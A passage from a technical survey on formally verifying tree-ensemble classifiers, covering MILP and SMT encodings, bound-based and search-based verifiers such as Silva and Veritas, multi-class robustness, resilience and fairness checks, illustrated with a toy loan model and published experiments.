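Boosted models benefit less from merging while the program is adding up their trees, because sums of real-valued leaf values rarely coincide. Murtovi compiled ten such models, with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4. In one, all the trees shared a single condition, and the final diagram had three nodes. In another, with nine features, the trees had 540 nodes in total and the diagram had 312,644. Compiling this larger diagram took almost 18 minutes, but 57 seconds when the program stopped adding trees wherever the remaining ones could no longer change the decision.

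Because so little merges during construction, Murtovi also developed a method that builds the final tree directly. It searches the ensemble depth-first, much like VoTE, and skips impossible paths before they take up memory. This avoids the large intermediate diagrams but misses some chances to share identical parts.

A diagram can need more memory than the list it replaces. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller verified tree ensembles that choose actions in planning problems. They tried two ways of finding which action an ensemble would choose in every possible situation, listing the leaf combinations and adding up diagrams, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The diagrams ran out of memory on several ensembles that the listing method could handle, including a forest with 30 trees of depth 15 that took 75 minutes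 to list.

The diagrams did much better when Schubert and Höller computed them only for the situations that the search had just reached. For a forest with ten trees of depth 10, this method took 12 seconds, while a full listing took 28 minutes. The method also solved four problems on which listing had failed, but it failed on two depth-15 forests that listing had solved, including the one with 30 trees.

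## How do exact solvers reach an answer without the full list?

An exact solver works from a separate description of each tree and rules out large groups of leaf combinations without listing them. For example, 100 one-split trees that each test a different feature have 2^100 leaf combinations, but the solver can describe them with 100 variables for the splits and 200 for the leaves. It can still take a long time to reach an answer, because the problem is NP-hard.

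Most exact methods use one of two kinds of solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers find the smallest or largest value of a linear expression when some variables must be whole numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula that combines logic and arithmetic.

### Writing trees as linear constraints

Kantchelian and colleagues used MILP to find minimal perturbations. Suppose the lender uses only its first two trees and an applicant has income 30 and g = 0. The score is −2 − 1 = −3, so the lender rejects the application. The task is to find the nearest applicant whom the lender would approve.

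Each split gets a variable that is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and trees that contain the same condition share a variable. Here, p₁ stands for "income below 40", p₂ for "income below 60" and q for "g = 0". An income below 40 is also below 60, so the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ prevents p₁ from being 1 while p₂ is 0. When a feature has more thresholds, the encoding sorts them and adds one such constraint for each neighbouring pair.

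Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the applicant reaches that leaf. Let a₁ and a₂ stand for the leaves of Tree 1, with values −2 and +1. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ stand for the leaves of Tree 2, with values −1, +0.5 and +1. The whole problem is then:

```
minimise D, subject to

p1 ≤ p2                                  order of the thresholds
a1 + a2 = 1                              one leaf in Tree 1
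a1 = p1                                  split on income 40
b1 + b2 + b3 = 1                         one leaf in Tree 2
b1 + b2 = p2                             split on income 60
b1 ≤ q ≤ 1 − b2                          split on g
−2·a1 + a2 − b1 + 0.5·b2 + b3 ≥ 0.5      positive score
30 − 10·p1 − 20·p2 ≤ D                   change in income
1 − q ≤ D                                change in g

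p1, p2 and q are 0 or 1
all leaf variables lie between 0 and 1
```

The split on g needs a looser constraint than the other two because applicants with high incomes never reach it. q must be 1 if b₁ is 1 and 0 if b₂ is 1, but it can be either if b₃ is 1.

The score constraint uses 0.5 because MILP does not allow strict inequalities such as "greater than 0", and every score in this model is a multiple of 0.5. The last two constraints measure distance. The applicant's income can stay at 30 if p₁ is 1, must rise to 40 if only p₂ is 1, and must rise to 60 if both are 0. The expression 30 − 10p₁ − 20p₂ gives the matching changes of 0, 10 and 30. Since D must be at least as large as the change in each feature, minimising D makes the largest change as small as possible.

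The leaf variables may take fractional values, but once the split variables are whole numbers, the constraints allow only one value for each leaf variable. For example, p₂ = 1 forces b₃ to be 0, and q = 0 forces b₁ to be 0, so b₂ must be 1. The solver therefore needs to search only over the splits, and Kantchelian and colleagues report that this saves time.

Users can add constraints to exclude unrealistic inputs. For example, if ten 0/1 features record which of ten regions an applicant lives in, one constraint can require exactly one of those features to be 1.

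### Branch and bound

MILP solvers usually use branch and bound, an algorithm that Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960. It first drops the requirement that some variables be whole numbers, which gives a much easier problem called the linear relaxation. The smallest D in the relaxation cannot be larger than the true answer, because dropping a requirement only adds possible solutions.

For the loan applicant, the relaxation gives D ≈ 6.67, with p₁ = 1/3, p₂ = 1 and q = 0. No real applicant has an income that is one-third below 40, but the result proves that every approved applicant is at least 6.67 away. The solver then branches on p₁, the variable with a fractional value:

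- With p₁ = 1, the income is below 40. Even the relaxation cannot reach a positive score, so the solver discards this branch.
- With p₁ = 0, the relaxation gives D = 10. An income of 40 and g = 1 achieve this distance with whole numbers, and the score is +1.5.

The nearest approved applicant is therefore at distance 10. The solver does not need to check incomes of 60 or more separately, because the bound of 10 also covers them. If g has to stay at 0, adding the constraint q = 1 raises this minimum distance to 30.

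In general, the solver can discard a branch if its relaxation has no solution, or if its bound is no better than the best solution found so far. A branch fixes only some of the splits, so discarding it rules out every combination of the others, which is up to 2^50 combinations if 50 splits are still open. In an example with four yes-or-no variables in *Integer programming solvers* (Vitercik, 2024), the algorithm visits 7 of the 31 nodes in the search tree.

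The method works well when the relaxation's bounds are close to the true answers. If they are too optimistic, the solver has to fix many variables before it can discard anything. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore avoided a common way of encoding "if … then" that uses large artificial constants and tends to give weak bounds. Solvers also tighten the bounds themselves. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes adding cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. It also describes simplifying the problem before the search begins. In the loan example, a solver could work out at the start that nobody with an income below 40 can get a positive score, and fix p₁ at 0.

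### Telling 2s from 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their encoding on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, using only the 2s and 6s. They trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4, which misclassified 0.25% of the test images. With up to 16 leaves per tree, such an ensemble has up to 10^1204 combinations of leaves, including combinations that no input can reach. For each of 100 selected test images, the Gurobi solver found the exact smallest change that would alter the ensemble's decision, under each of four measures of distance.

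The boosted ensemble and a random forest were the easiest models to fool, even though they were about as accurate as most of the others. For a neural network and a support vector machine, the researchers could search for small changes that fooled the model but couldn't prove that no smaller ones exist, so these two models may be less robust than they appeared. The comparison with the linear models is more reliable because the solver found exact answers for them too.

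Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to make the boosted ensemble more robust. Before training each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to mislead the current model, and added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. The new ensemble had 1,000 trees of depth 6 and misclassified 0.20% of the test images. It was much harder to verify, and Gurobi had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

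They therefore gave Gurobi a good approximate solution to start from and recorded the best one it found within an hour. When distance was measured by the number of pixels changed, the changes it found for the new model were larger than those for the original. This doesn't prove that the new model was more robust, since a longer search might have found a smaller change. For the other three measures of distance, the changes were smaller than the exact minimum for the original model, which proves that the new model was less robust by those measures.

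### Writing trees as logical formulas

For an SMT solver, each tree becomes a nested if-then-else expression:

```
tree1 = if(income < 40, −2, 1)
tree2 = if(income < 60, if(g = 0, −1, 0.5), 1)
```

To prove that the two-tree lender never approves anyone with an income below 40, we ask the solver for a counterexample:

income < 40 and tree1 + tree2 > 0.

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. For the same query on incomes below 60, it would return a counterexample, such as an applicant with income 50 and g = 1.

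The solver assigns "true" or "false" to the conditions and uses arithmetic to check whether these assignments can all hold together. When they conflict, it looks for the combination of assignments that caused the conflict and never tries that combination again. In the first query, an income below 40 conflicts with a positive score whatever the value of g, so the solver doesn't need to try each group separately.

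An SMT solver of this kind returns only yes or no, so finding a minimal perturbation takes a series of queries with different radii. MILP finds it directly. SMT is convenient for requirements with several conditions, because the user can write them into the formula almost unchanged.

Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, used the SMT solver Z3 to check robustness, with a limit of ten minutes per input. They first removed every leaf outside the given radius. For models that recognise all ten digits, with trees of depth 10 and the smallest of three radii, Z3 timed out on none of the images with 20 trees, 8.5% with 50 and 60% with 100. House-price models caused no timeouts below 500 trees. These models have only 19 features, but the number of features does not fully explain the difference, since only about 1% of checks timed out on images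 of traffic signs, which have about four times as many features as the digits.

### Checking a model of ground failure

Solvers can also check requirements other than robustness. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar used Z3 to check whether models follow basic rules of geotechnical engineering. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake weakens wet soil and the ground slides sideways towards a free face, such as a riverbank. The models use the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope and the strength of the shaking to predict whether a site will spread. The data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand.

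Kumar checked four requirements:

- **Groundwater:** the model never predicts spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- **Distance:** the model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face if the shaking is below 0.35 times gravity.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance requirement, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

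The main model was a boosted ensemble of 100 trees of depth 5, with 2,380 leaves in total, trained with the XGBoost library. Kumar also tested explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up functions that each use only one or two features. Kumar then trained versions of both types with monotone constraints, which ensure that increasing a feature's value can move the prediction in only one direction.

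| Model | Test accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM | 80.1% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM, all four features constrained | 67.2% | fails | holds | holds | holds |

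For the unconstrained XGBoost model, Z3 found each counterexample within a second. In one case, increasing the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 times gravity lowered the score by 0.15. The EBMs took longer because their formulas were larger, with about 26,000 if-then-else terms in total. The slowest query took 22 minutes. For the constrained XGBoost model, Kumar proved the shaking requirement one tree at a time, which took 0.6 seconds in total.

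The monotone constraints guarantee the shaking requirement but not the groundwater one. Deeper groundwater can never raise the score, but the score can still be above zero at 5 metres. The constrained XGBoost model still predicted spreading at a site with groundwater 5.014 metres deep, because the site was only 11 metres from a free face. The fully constrained EBM failed by a much smaller margin, with a predicted probability of 50.3%.

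The unconstrained XGBoost model violated the groundwater requirement at every threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 metres, so the choice of 5 metres does not explain its failure. The thresholds in the distance requirement are specific to Christchurch, and only four training sites meet its conditions. None of the four spread, so the model had little evidence to learn the rule from.

The constraints reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points for both types of model. The fully constrained EBM was still about 9 points more accurate than always predicting "no spreading", which would be right for 58% of sites. Verification shows that the more accurate models break the rules, but it cannot show whether the patterns they learned are errors or real features of the local ground.

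Kumar also looked for violations of the distance requirement by testing the unconstrained XGBoost model on a regular grid. Testing 1.6 billion inputs took 184 seconds and found no violations, while Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a strip about 5 metres wide, narrower than the grid's spacing. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can do, because only 2% of the grid points met the conditions of the requirement. Testing one input between each pair of neighbouring thresholds would have found the strip.

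### Rounding and what a proof covers

Z3 computes with exact numbers, but XGBoost stores inputs, thresholds and leaf values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have only about seven significant digits. XGBoost's documentation gives the example of a tree that tests whether a date, written as a number, is below 20180132. The date 20180131 should lead to a leaf with the value 0.51. But the 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 20180131, so XGBoost rounds it up to 20180132 and sends the input to the other leaf, with the value −0.33.

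A verifier that ignored this could prove a property that the deployed model violates. Kumar therefore converted the inputs, thresholds and leaf values to 32-bit numbers. Comparing these numbers involves no further rounding, so the formula and the program choose the same leaves.

The program can still round when it adds the leaf values, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose three trees return 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to the first number leaves it unchanged, so adding the values in this order gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on neural networks, proves that bounds calculated for one order can fail to include the result of another.

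Real leaf values are much smaller, and so are the errors. In the standard error model, which *TAO* (2025) sets out, each 32-bit addition changes the result by at most one part in 2^24 (about 17 million). For 100 trees with leaf values between −0.5 and 0.5, the total error is at most about 0.0003, whatever the order of the additions. So if a solver proves that the exact score always stays below −0.0003, the deployed program will also reject every input the proof covers. Proving only that the score stays below zero would not guarantee this.

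A counterexample is easier to confirm than a proof because one can run the deployed model on it, as Kumar did, while a proof covers too many inputs to run. However, Kumar's tree-by-tree proof of the shaking requirement holds despite rounding, as long as the program always adds the trees' outputs in the same sequence. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if no tree's output falls, the rounded sum cannot fall either.

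Another approach, used by VoTE, is to reproduce the program's arithmetic exactly, which requires knowing how each library works. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used 32-bit numbers to match CatBoost, but the *Float precision* documentation for tidypredict, a tool that converts models into database queries, lists CatBoost's leaf values as 64-bit. SMT solvers can also model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, but *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) reports that they often run out of time or memory on large industrial problems.

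MILP solvers can also give wrong answers because they round their calculations and accept small violations of the constraints. *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* (2025) describes a case in which SCIP, an open-source solver, returned a solution to a problem known to have none. In verification, such a solution would be a false counterexample, and running the model on it would expose the error. Discarding a branch that contains a real counterexample would be more serious, because the solver would then report a false proof.

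*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a mode that avoids these errors and can write out a proof for a separate program to check. It was about ten times slower than the default mode. With a two-hour limit, it solved 161 of 350 test runs, compared with 342 for the default.

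## What can be proved when an exact answer takes too long?

A verifier can often prove that a decision is robust without finding the exact worst case. Suppose the lender rejects an applicant, and let v* be the highest score that anyone within radius r of this applicant can get. The rejection is robust if v* is below zero. Computing v* may take hours, but a proven upper bound on v* is enough if it is also below zero. For example, if the verifier proves that nobody within the radius can score more than −0.5, the rejection is robust whether v* is −0.5 or −3.

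When an exact answer takes too long, a verifier can compute an upper bound on the score a rejected applicant could reach within a given perturbation radius. (For an approved applicant, it needs a lower bound on the lowest score instead.) If the upper bound is below zero, no counterexample exists within that radius. If it is above zero, a counterexample may exist or the bound may be too loose, so verification by bounds alone is sound but not complete. A binary search finds the largest radius at which the proof succeeds, which is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation r*.

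### The best leaf of every tree

The simplest upper bound is the one that VoTE uses for pruning, the sum of every tree's highest leaf value. For robustness, only leaves within the radius count. But the best leaves of different trees may be incompatible. Take two trees that both test income:

| Income | Tree P | Tree Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 40 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 40 to below 60 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
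| 60 or more | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The bound is 2 + 2 = 4, but the true maximum is 1, because nobody has an income that is both below 40 and at least 60. If we add a third tree, R, which tests only debt and returns −2 below 50 and −3 otherwise, the highest possible score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the model rejects everyone. The bound is 4 − 2 = 2, which is too high to prove this.

The slack grows with the ensemble. With 50 copies of P and Q, the bound would be 200 and the true maximum 50.

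### Merging a few trees at a time

Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging small groups of trees exactly. Merging P and Q gives a single tree with three leaves, worth +1, −2 and +1. Its highest leaf is +1, so the bound for the whole model becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which proves that the model rejects everyone.

The method first discards every leaf outside the radius and divides the trees into small groups, such as pairs. Within each group, it lists all combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap and treats each combination as one leaf of a larger tree. The sum of the merged trees' best leaf values is a bound. The method can then repeat the merging on the new trees, which never worsens the bound because the best leaf value of a merged pair can't exceed the sum of the two separate best values. With pairs, an ensemble of 100 trees is reduced to 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, when the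 bound is exact.

Few runs reach an exact answer. Four trees with 64 leaves each can have almost 17 million combinations of leaves, and eight such trees can have about 2.8 × 10^14, although a small perturbation radius removes most of them. The user can stop after any level and keep the latest bound.

The result also depends on which trees share a group. Merging P with R leaves the bound at +2, because a condition on income never conflicts with one on debt. Chen and colleagues describe an improvement that takes less computation, but its result depends on the order of the trees. It checks only that each chosen leaf overlaps the one before it. The order P, Q, R gives the exact maximum of −1, but P, R, Q gives +2 because P and Q, whose leaves conflict, are no longer adjacent.

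In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared merging with the MILP method of Kantchelian and colleagues on boosted models for nine datasets. These are five of them:

| Dataset | Bound as a share of the exact r* | Merging, time per input | MILP, time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99% | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| Diabetes | 86% | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 5.1 s | 367 s |
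| Webspam | 66% | 0.4 s | 47 s |
| HIGGS | 79% | 1.29 s | 68 min |

Across all nine datasets, the average bound was between 66% and 100% of the average exact value. The bound for a particular input may be looser. The ratios are also less certain for the four datasets on which MILP was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on 50 inputs instead of 500.

The linear relaxation of the MILP problem also gives lower bounds on r*, but it did much worse. Its bounds were between an eighth and a third of the exact value, and it still took 50 minutes per input on HIGGS.

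Merging worked about as well on models trained to resist attacks, giving bounds of 70% to 100% of the exact value. For one such model, with 200 trees, Chen and colleagues proved that 78% of the MNIST test images keep their correct label when every pixel may change by up to a fifth of the brightness range. The computation took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes with MILP.

### Splitting the input space

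Instead of merging trees, a verifier can divide the inputs into smaller boxes until a simple bound settles each one, as VoTE does when it prunes. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, take a similar approach in their tool Silva. Abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for analysing computer programs, runs a program on a rough description of a set of inputs. The description may include extra inputs but never leaves any out, so anything the analysis rules out is impossible. Silva uses boxes as its descriptions.

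Silva starts with the box of inputs within the radius and computes the lowest and highest score that each class could get there. Suppose the ranges for four classes are 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The second and fourth classes can't win, because the third always gets at least 5. The first and third both could, so the box is undecided. Silva then splits it along the leaf boxes of one tree and computes new ranges for each piece:

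- If the original class is the only possible winner, the piece is finished.
- If the original class can no longer win, every input in the piece is a counterexample, and Silva stops.
- Otherwise, Silva splits the piece again, using the next tree.

After the last tree, each piece lies in a single leaf of every tree, so the scores are exact. Ranzato and Zanella prove that the method is sound and complete. Unlike VoTE, Silva keeps all the undecided pieces in memory, which is why it needs so much more memory. This lets it choose the piece that seems most likely to contain a counterexample.

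The completeness proof requires descriptions that match the trees' questions exactly. Boxes do this when each question tests one feature. For trees whose questions compare two features, Ranzato and Zanella suggest octagons, which also have diagonal sides.

Ranzato and Zanella tested Silva on the 10,000 MNIST test images, allowing every pixel to become brighter or darker by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. A random forest with 50 trees of depth 10 was 94.4% accurate, but only 30.2% of the images were both correctly classified and robust to this change. For a boosted model with 100 trees of the same depth, the figures were 96.2% and 93.0%. Boosted models do not always do better, since the forests were more accurate and more stable on a dataset of electric motor measurements.

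Silva took 4,353 seconds to check the forest and 147 seconds to check the boosted model. The version of VoTE available at the time took 7,704 and 974 seconds on similar models, but it was faster than Silva on a smaller forest.

A few inputs can take up most of the time. For one boosted model on the motor data, Silva took 0.8 seconds per input on average and less than 30 seconds for 99.79% of inputs, but almost 23 minutes for the slowest. A time limit therefore reduces precision only slightly when measuring robustness over a whole test set. With a limit of 60 seconds per image, Silva proved that a forest with 75 trees is robust on between 19.4% and 20.2% of the MNIST test images.

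Splitting also helps a general-purpose solver give partial answers. The program in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) first removes all branches that the question makes unreachable, then gives an SMT solver a limited time to answer. If the solver runs out of time, the program splits the inputs in two at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, and tries again on each half.

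As with a partial list of configurations, a solver that stops early has still proved the property for every part of the input space where it has ruled out counterexamples. An expert who examines the unfinished parts may recognise that one contains only physically impossible inputs and add a constraint that excludes it.

### Searching the best combinations first

Merging treats all overlapping leaves alike, even those that could never contribute to the highest score. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos and colleagues introduced Veritas, which extends the most promising combinations of leaves first. Veritas solves their general optimisation problem, so it can check sensitivity as well as robustness.

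Veritas builds combinations one tree at a time and gives each partial combination an optimistic estimate,

f = g + h,

where g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, h adds the highest leaf value that is still compatible with those choices. No way of completing the combination can score more than f. Veritas keeps a list of partial combinations and always extends the one with the highest estimate. This is the A* algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, applied to leaves instead of roads.

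For trees P and Q, the search goes as follows:

- Before choosing any leaves, the estimate is 2 + 2 = 4.
- Veritas adds the leaves of P. For incomes below 40, g is 2 and the only compatible leaf of Q gives −1, so f is 1. For incomes of 40 or more, g is −1 and the best leaf of Q gives +2, so f is also 1.
- Veritas extends the low-income combination with its leaf of Q, which completes it with a score of 1. Nothing else on the list has a higher estimate, so the maximum is exactly 1.

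Veritas never has to search incomes from 40 to below 60 separately. If the user had stopped it after the second step, the upper bound would have fallen from 4 to 1. The highest estimate on the list is always a valid upper bound, so Veritas can report a bound whenever it stops.

Every complete combination gives a lower bound on the maximum, along with an input that achieves it. But in a large ensemble, A* may switch between thousands of partial combinations before it completes any. So Veritas also searches with the formula f = g + εh, where ε is between 0 and 1. Giving less weight to h, the optimistic part, favours combinations that already include many trees. The first complete combination may not be the best, but if all leaf values are positive, the true maximum is at most its score divided by ε. Veritas gradually raises ε to find better combinations.

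When Veritas checks a rejected applicant, it can stop before finding the ensemble's exact maximum output. An upper bound on that maximum below zero proves robustness, and a lower bound above zero gives a counterexample.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on MNIST, using boosted models with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit. In 12,600 calculations, each limited to ten seconds, Veritas always found the tighter upper bound. In 98% of cases, it reached merging's best bound sooner than merging did, and in 59% it was more than 1,000 times as fast. The practical benefit was smaller, since the tighter bounds improved the guaranteed distance in only 15.5% of the searches. But Veritas also proved that its distance was optimal in 99% of the searches.

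A harder experiment used 2,160 random questions on each of four datasets, with up to 500 trees and a 30-second limit. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging. When it didn't, the gap between its bounds was usually much smaller than merging's. The gap was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets and in 69% on the fourth, a version of HIGGS, compared with between 3% and 11% for merging.

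In the version of their paper published in 2021, Devos and colleagues are more cautious about the advantage of Veritas over merging, saying that its approximations are better and often faster to compute. They say merging tends to stall after two or three levels because each level takes exponentially more time and memory than the last. They also report that Veritas is typically an order of magnitude faster than exact methods.

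Veritas's general formulation lets it answer some unusual questions. Devos and colleagues trained a model with 100 trees to predict a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. They then used Veritas to find which extra words would raise the prediction most. For a video described by "live", "breaking", "news" and "war", adding "big" and "trailers" multiplied the predicted views by about 100.

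### Which verifier is fastest?

No one tool is fastest for every task. For robustness around a single input, Veritas has the strongest published results among the general-purpose verifiers, although its own designers ran the main comparisons. For sensitivity, the method of Varshney and colleagues has handled the largest models, with up to 800 trees. Listing a model's configurations, as in *OC-space*, may be quicker when a user has many questions about that model. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* gives a polynomial-time method that is faster still for ensembles with a special structure and for some measures of distance.

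MILP is slow but still widely used. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) used it to compare training methods and measured verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. It also found that verification time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles were often faster to verify than forests, by up to a factor of ten, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the training method may not be the cause.

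### When a model has more than two classes

A multi-class model predicts the class with the highest score. Most verifiers handle only two classes, so they compare classes in pairs. Subtracting one class's score from another's gives an ordinary tree ensemble, and the sign of its output shows which class has the higher score. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) show in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that this reduction can fail when the verifier must determine whether an attacker can force the model to predict a particular class.

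They give the example of a forest with three trees that assigns people to one of three classes, here called A, B and C, by age, height and body mass index (BMI). Suppose an attacker wants the model to choose A. The pairwise checks find these two people:

| Person | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age 32, height 175, BMI 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 | C |
| age 32, height 201, BMI 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 | B |

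Suppose a model chooses among classes A, B and C. A beats B only for people shorter than 200 and beats C only for people of at least 200, so the model never chooses A. Checking A against B and C separately can still make the attack seem possible, because each check ignores the third class and the two can succeed on different people.

Devos, Cascioli and Davis tested 136,000 attacks of this kind on seven datasets. They report that on the six real datasets, the pairwise method gave incorrect results in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted models and 9% to 27% for forests. On a simple artificial dataset, the range was 2% to 5%.

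In these cases, every pairwise check succeeded but none of the inputs found was a working attack. On a dataset of handwritten letters with 26 classes, this happened 30% of the time for the boosted model. That 30% consists of 14% in which an attack existed but the pairwise method missed it, and 16% in which there was no attack. A verifier that reported a possible attack whenever all the checks succeeded would therefore be wrong 16% of the time.

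The pairwise method also errs in only one direction. It never gives a false proof of safety, because if a single check proves that some rival always beats the target class, the target is out of reach. The method works correctly for ordinary robustness, where the question is whether the decision can change at all, because the original class loses exactly when at least one other class beats it, and one pair is enough to establish that.

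The repair is to search for a single input that maximises

target score − highest rival score.

Veritas needs a new optimistic estimate for this. It finds the lowest score each rival could still get, and subtracts the largest of these from the highest score the target could still get. In the example, before the search has fixed any leaves, A could get at most 18, while B must get at least 3 and C at least 5, so the first estimate is 18 − 5 = 13. As the search adds leaves, the estimate falls to −1, which proves that A never wins. A comes closest when it scores 18 and B scores 19.

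For boosted models, the correct method was slower than the pairwise check, taking 0.84 seconds per question on MNIST compared with less than 0.01, because it has to consider the trees of all ten classes together instead of only two. In forests, where all classes share the same trees, the correct method was sometimes faster. Devos, Cascioli and Davis kept their models small enough to avoid timeouts, so these times don't show how long the method takes on large ensembles.

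### Robustness beyond the test set

A robustness score of 70% on a test set covers only the inputs in that set. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) object that a slightly different sample from the same population could give a quite different score. In the loan model, for example, the applicant with income 55, debt 40 and g = 0 has a minimal perturbation of 10, so the approval is robust at radius 5. If the test set had instead contained an otherwise identical applicant with a debt of 46, the approval would not be robust, because raising the debt by 4 leads to a rejection.

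To measure the effect, Calzavara and colleagues made 100 variants of each of three test sets by shifting every input slightly at random. They used ensembles of seven trees and an attacker who could change one feature by a fixed amount. With the largest shifts on a diabetes dataset, the robustness of the standard model ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%, while its accuracy ranged only from 68.8% to 72.7%. The robustness of a model trained to resist attacks still ranged from 67.5% to 73.4%.

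Resilience is a stricter property than robustness. A model is resilient at an input x if it classifies x correctly and no permitted attack changes its decision for x or for any input within a distance ε of x. The loan approval at income 55 and debt 40 is resilient for attacks of radius 5 and ε = 4. It is not resilient for ε = 6, because that distance includes the applicant with a debt of 46, for whom an attack can change the decision.

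If an attacker can change every feature by up to r, and distance means the largest change in any feature, a decision is resilient exactly when it is correct and robust at radius r + ε. In the loan example, 5 + 4 is below the minimal perturbation of 10, and 5 + 6 is above it. An ordinary robustness verifier can then check resilience. Other kinds of attack, such as those that can change only one feature, need more work.

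Calzavara and colleagues handle these attacks by analysing the model without any test data. Their program finds the regions near each tree's thresholds where an attack could move an input to a leaf with a different class. It then checks whether the whole ensemble's vote could change there. The program discards a region if the vote cannot change, and splits it and checks again if this is unclear. Everything outside the remaining regions is certainly stable. A test input counts as resilient if a verifier proves it robust and its whole neighbourhood lies in the stable part.

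This gives a lower bound on resilience, and the least robust inputs among the 100 variants give an upper bound. For a seven-tree model on a genetic dataset, robustness was 68.6%, while resilience was between 61.2% and 64.0%. The largest drop, from 94.1% to 79.3%, was for a single tree trained on a breast cancer dataset to resist attacks. The lower and upper bounds on its resilience were both 79.3%, so the drop was not due to an imprecise analysis.

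The program analyses a model only once, and the result applies to any test set. But the analysis took about 16 minutes for 17 trees, even on 20 processor threads. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound, and for the 17-tree model the bound had almost stopped improving after 120 rounds. Calzavara and colleagues applied the analysis only to ensembles that vote, leaving boosted models for later work. The user must also choose ε, and the result does not cover inputs further than ε from every test case.

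## Can a protected attribute change a decision?

A lender can answer this question for a known applicant by running the model twice, once with g = 0 and once with g = 1, and comparing the decisions. It can repeat this for everyone in its records, but the results do not cover people who have not applied yet. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* argues that this limitation matters most for minorities, because a test set may contain too few of them to be representative.

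To prove that a protected attribute never changes a decision, a verifier must cover every possible applicant. A robustness verifier can ignore leaves outside the given radius, but here income and debt may take any value, so the verifier cannot rule out any leaf at the start. It must either find a sensitive pair, meaning two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute but receive different decisions, or prove that none exists.

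### Two copies of the model

The usual method encodes two copies of the ensemble in a single query, each with its own input. The constraints require the two inputs to match on all unprotected features, the first copy's score to be positive, and the second copy's score to be negative. If the solver proves that no pair of inputs satisfies these constraints, the protected features can never change a decision.

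Using two copies squares the number of leaf combinations. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, the upper limit rises from about 10^180 to 10^361. The equality constraints remove most of these combinations. In the loan model, the thresholds divide applicants into three income ranges, two debt ranges and two values of g, giving 12 types of applicant and 144 ordered pairs of types. But both members of a sensitive pair must have the same income and debt, so only six comparisons remain, one for each combination of an income range and a debt range.

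The number of comparisons still grows exponentially with the number of unprotected features. Treating more features as protected can make the task easier, because fewer features have to match. Varshney and colleagues let between one and five features vary at once and found that their verifier ran faster when more features varied.

*Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) uses two copies of a random forest, with inputs that differ only in the chosen attributes, to find what share of the trees can change their votes. This check detects changed decisions, but also a drop from a unanimous vote to a narrow majority that leaves the decision the same. The experiments used ten forests, differing only in random seed, trained on Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

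Gisolfi proved that changing sex alone can change at most 30% to 60% of the votes, depending on the forest. When race and sex could change together, the limits rose to between 50% and 80%, so checking protected attributes one at a time can understate their combined influence. The forests' accuracy varied much less, from 81% to 84%, and the most accurate forest did not have the lowest limit for sex.

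For one forest, Gisolfi also listed every counterexample in which only race and sex differ and a large majority of the trees change their votes. Among those that compare white men with otherwise identical white women, 1,386 favoured the men and 25 favoured the women. These are counts of regions of the input space, each of which may contain many people or none.

### A solver for 0/1 constraints

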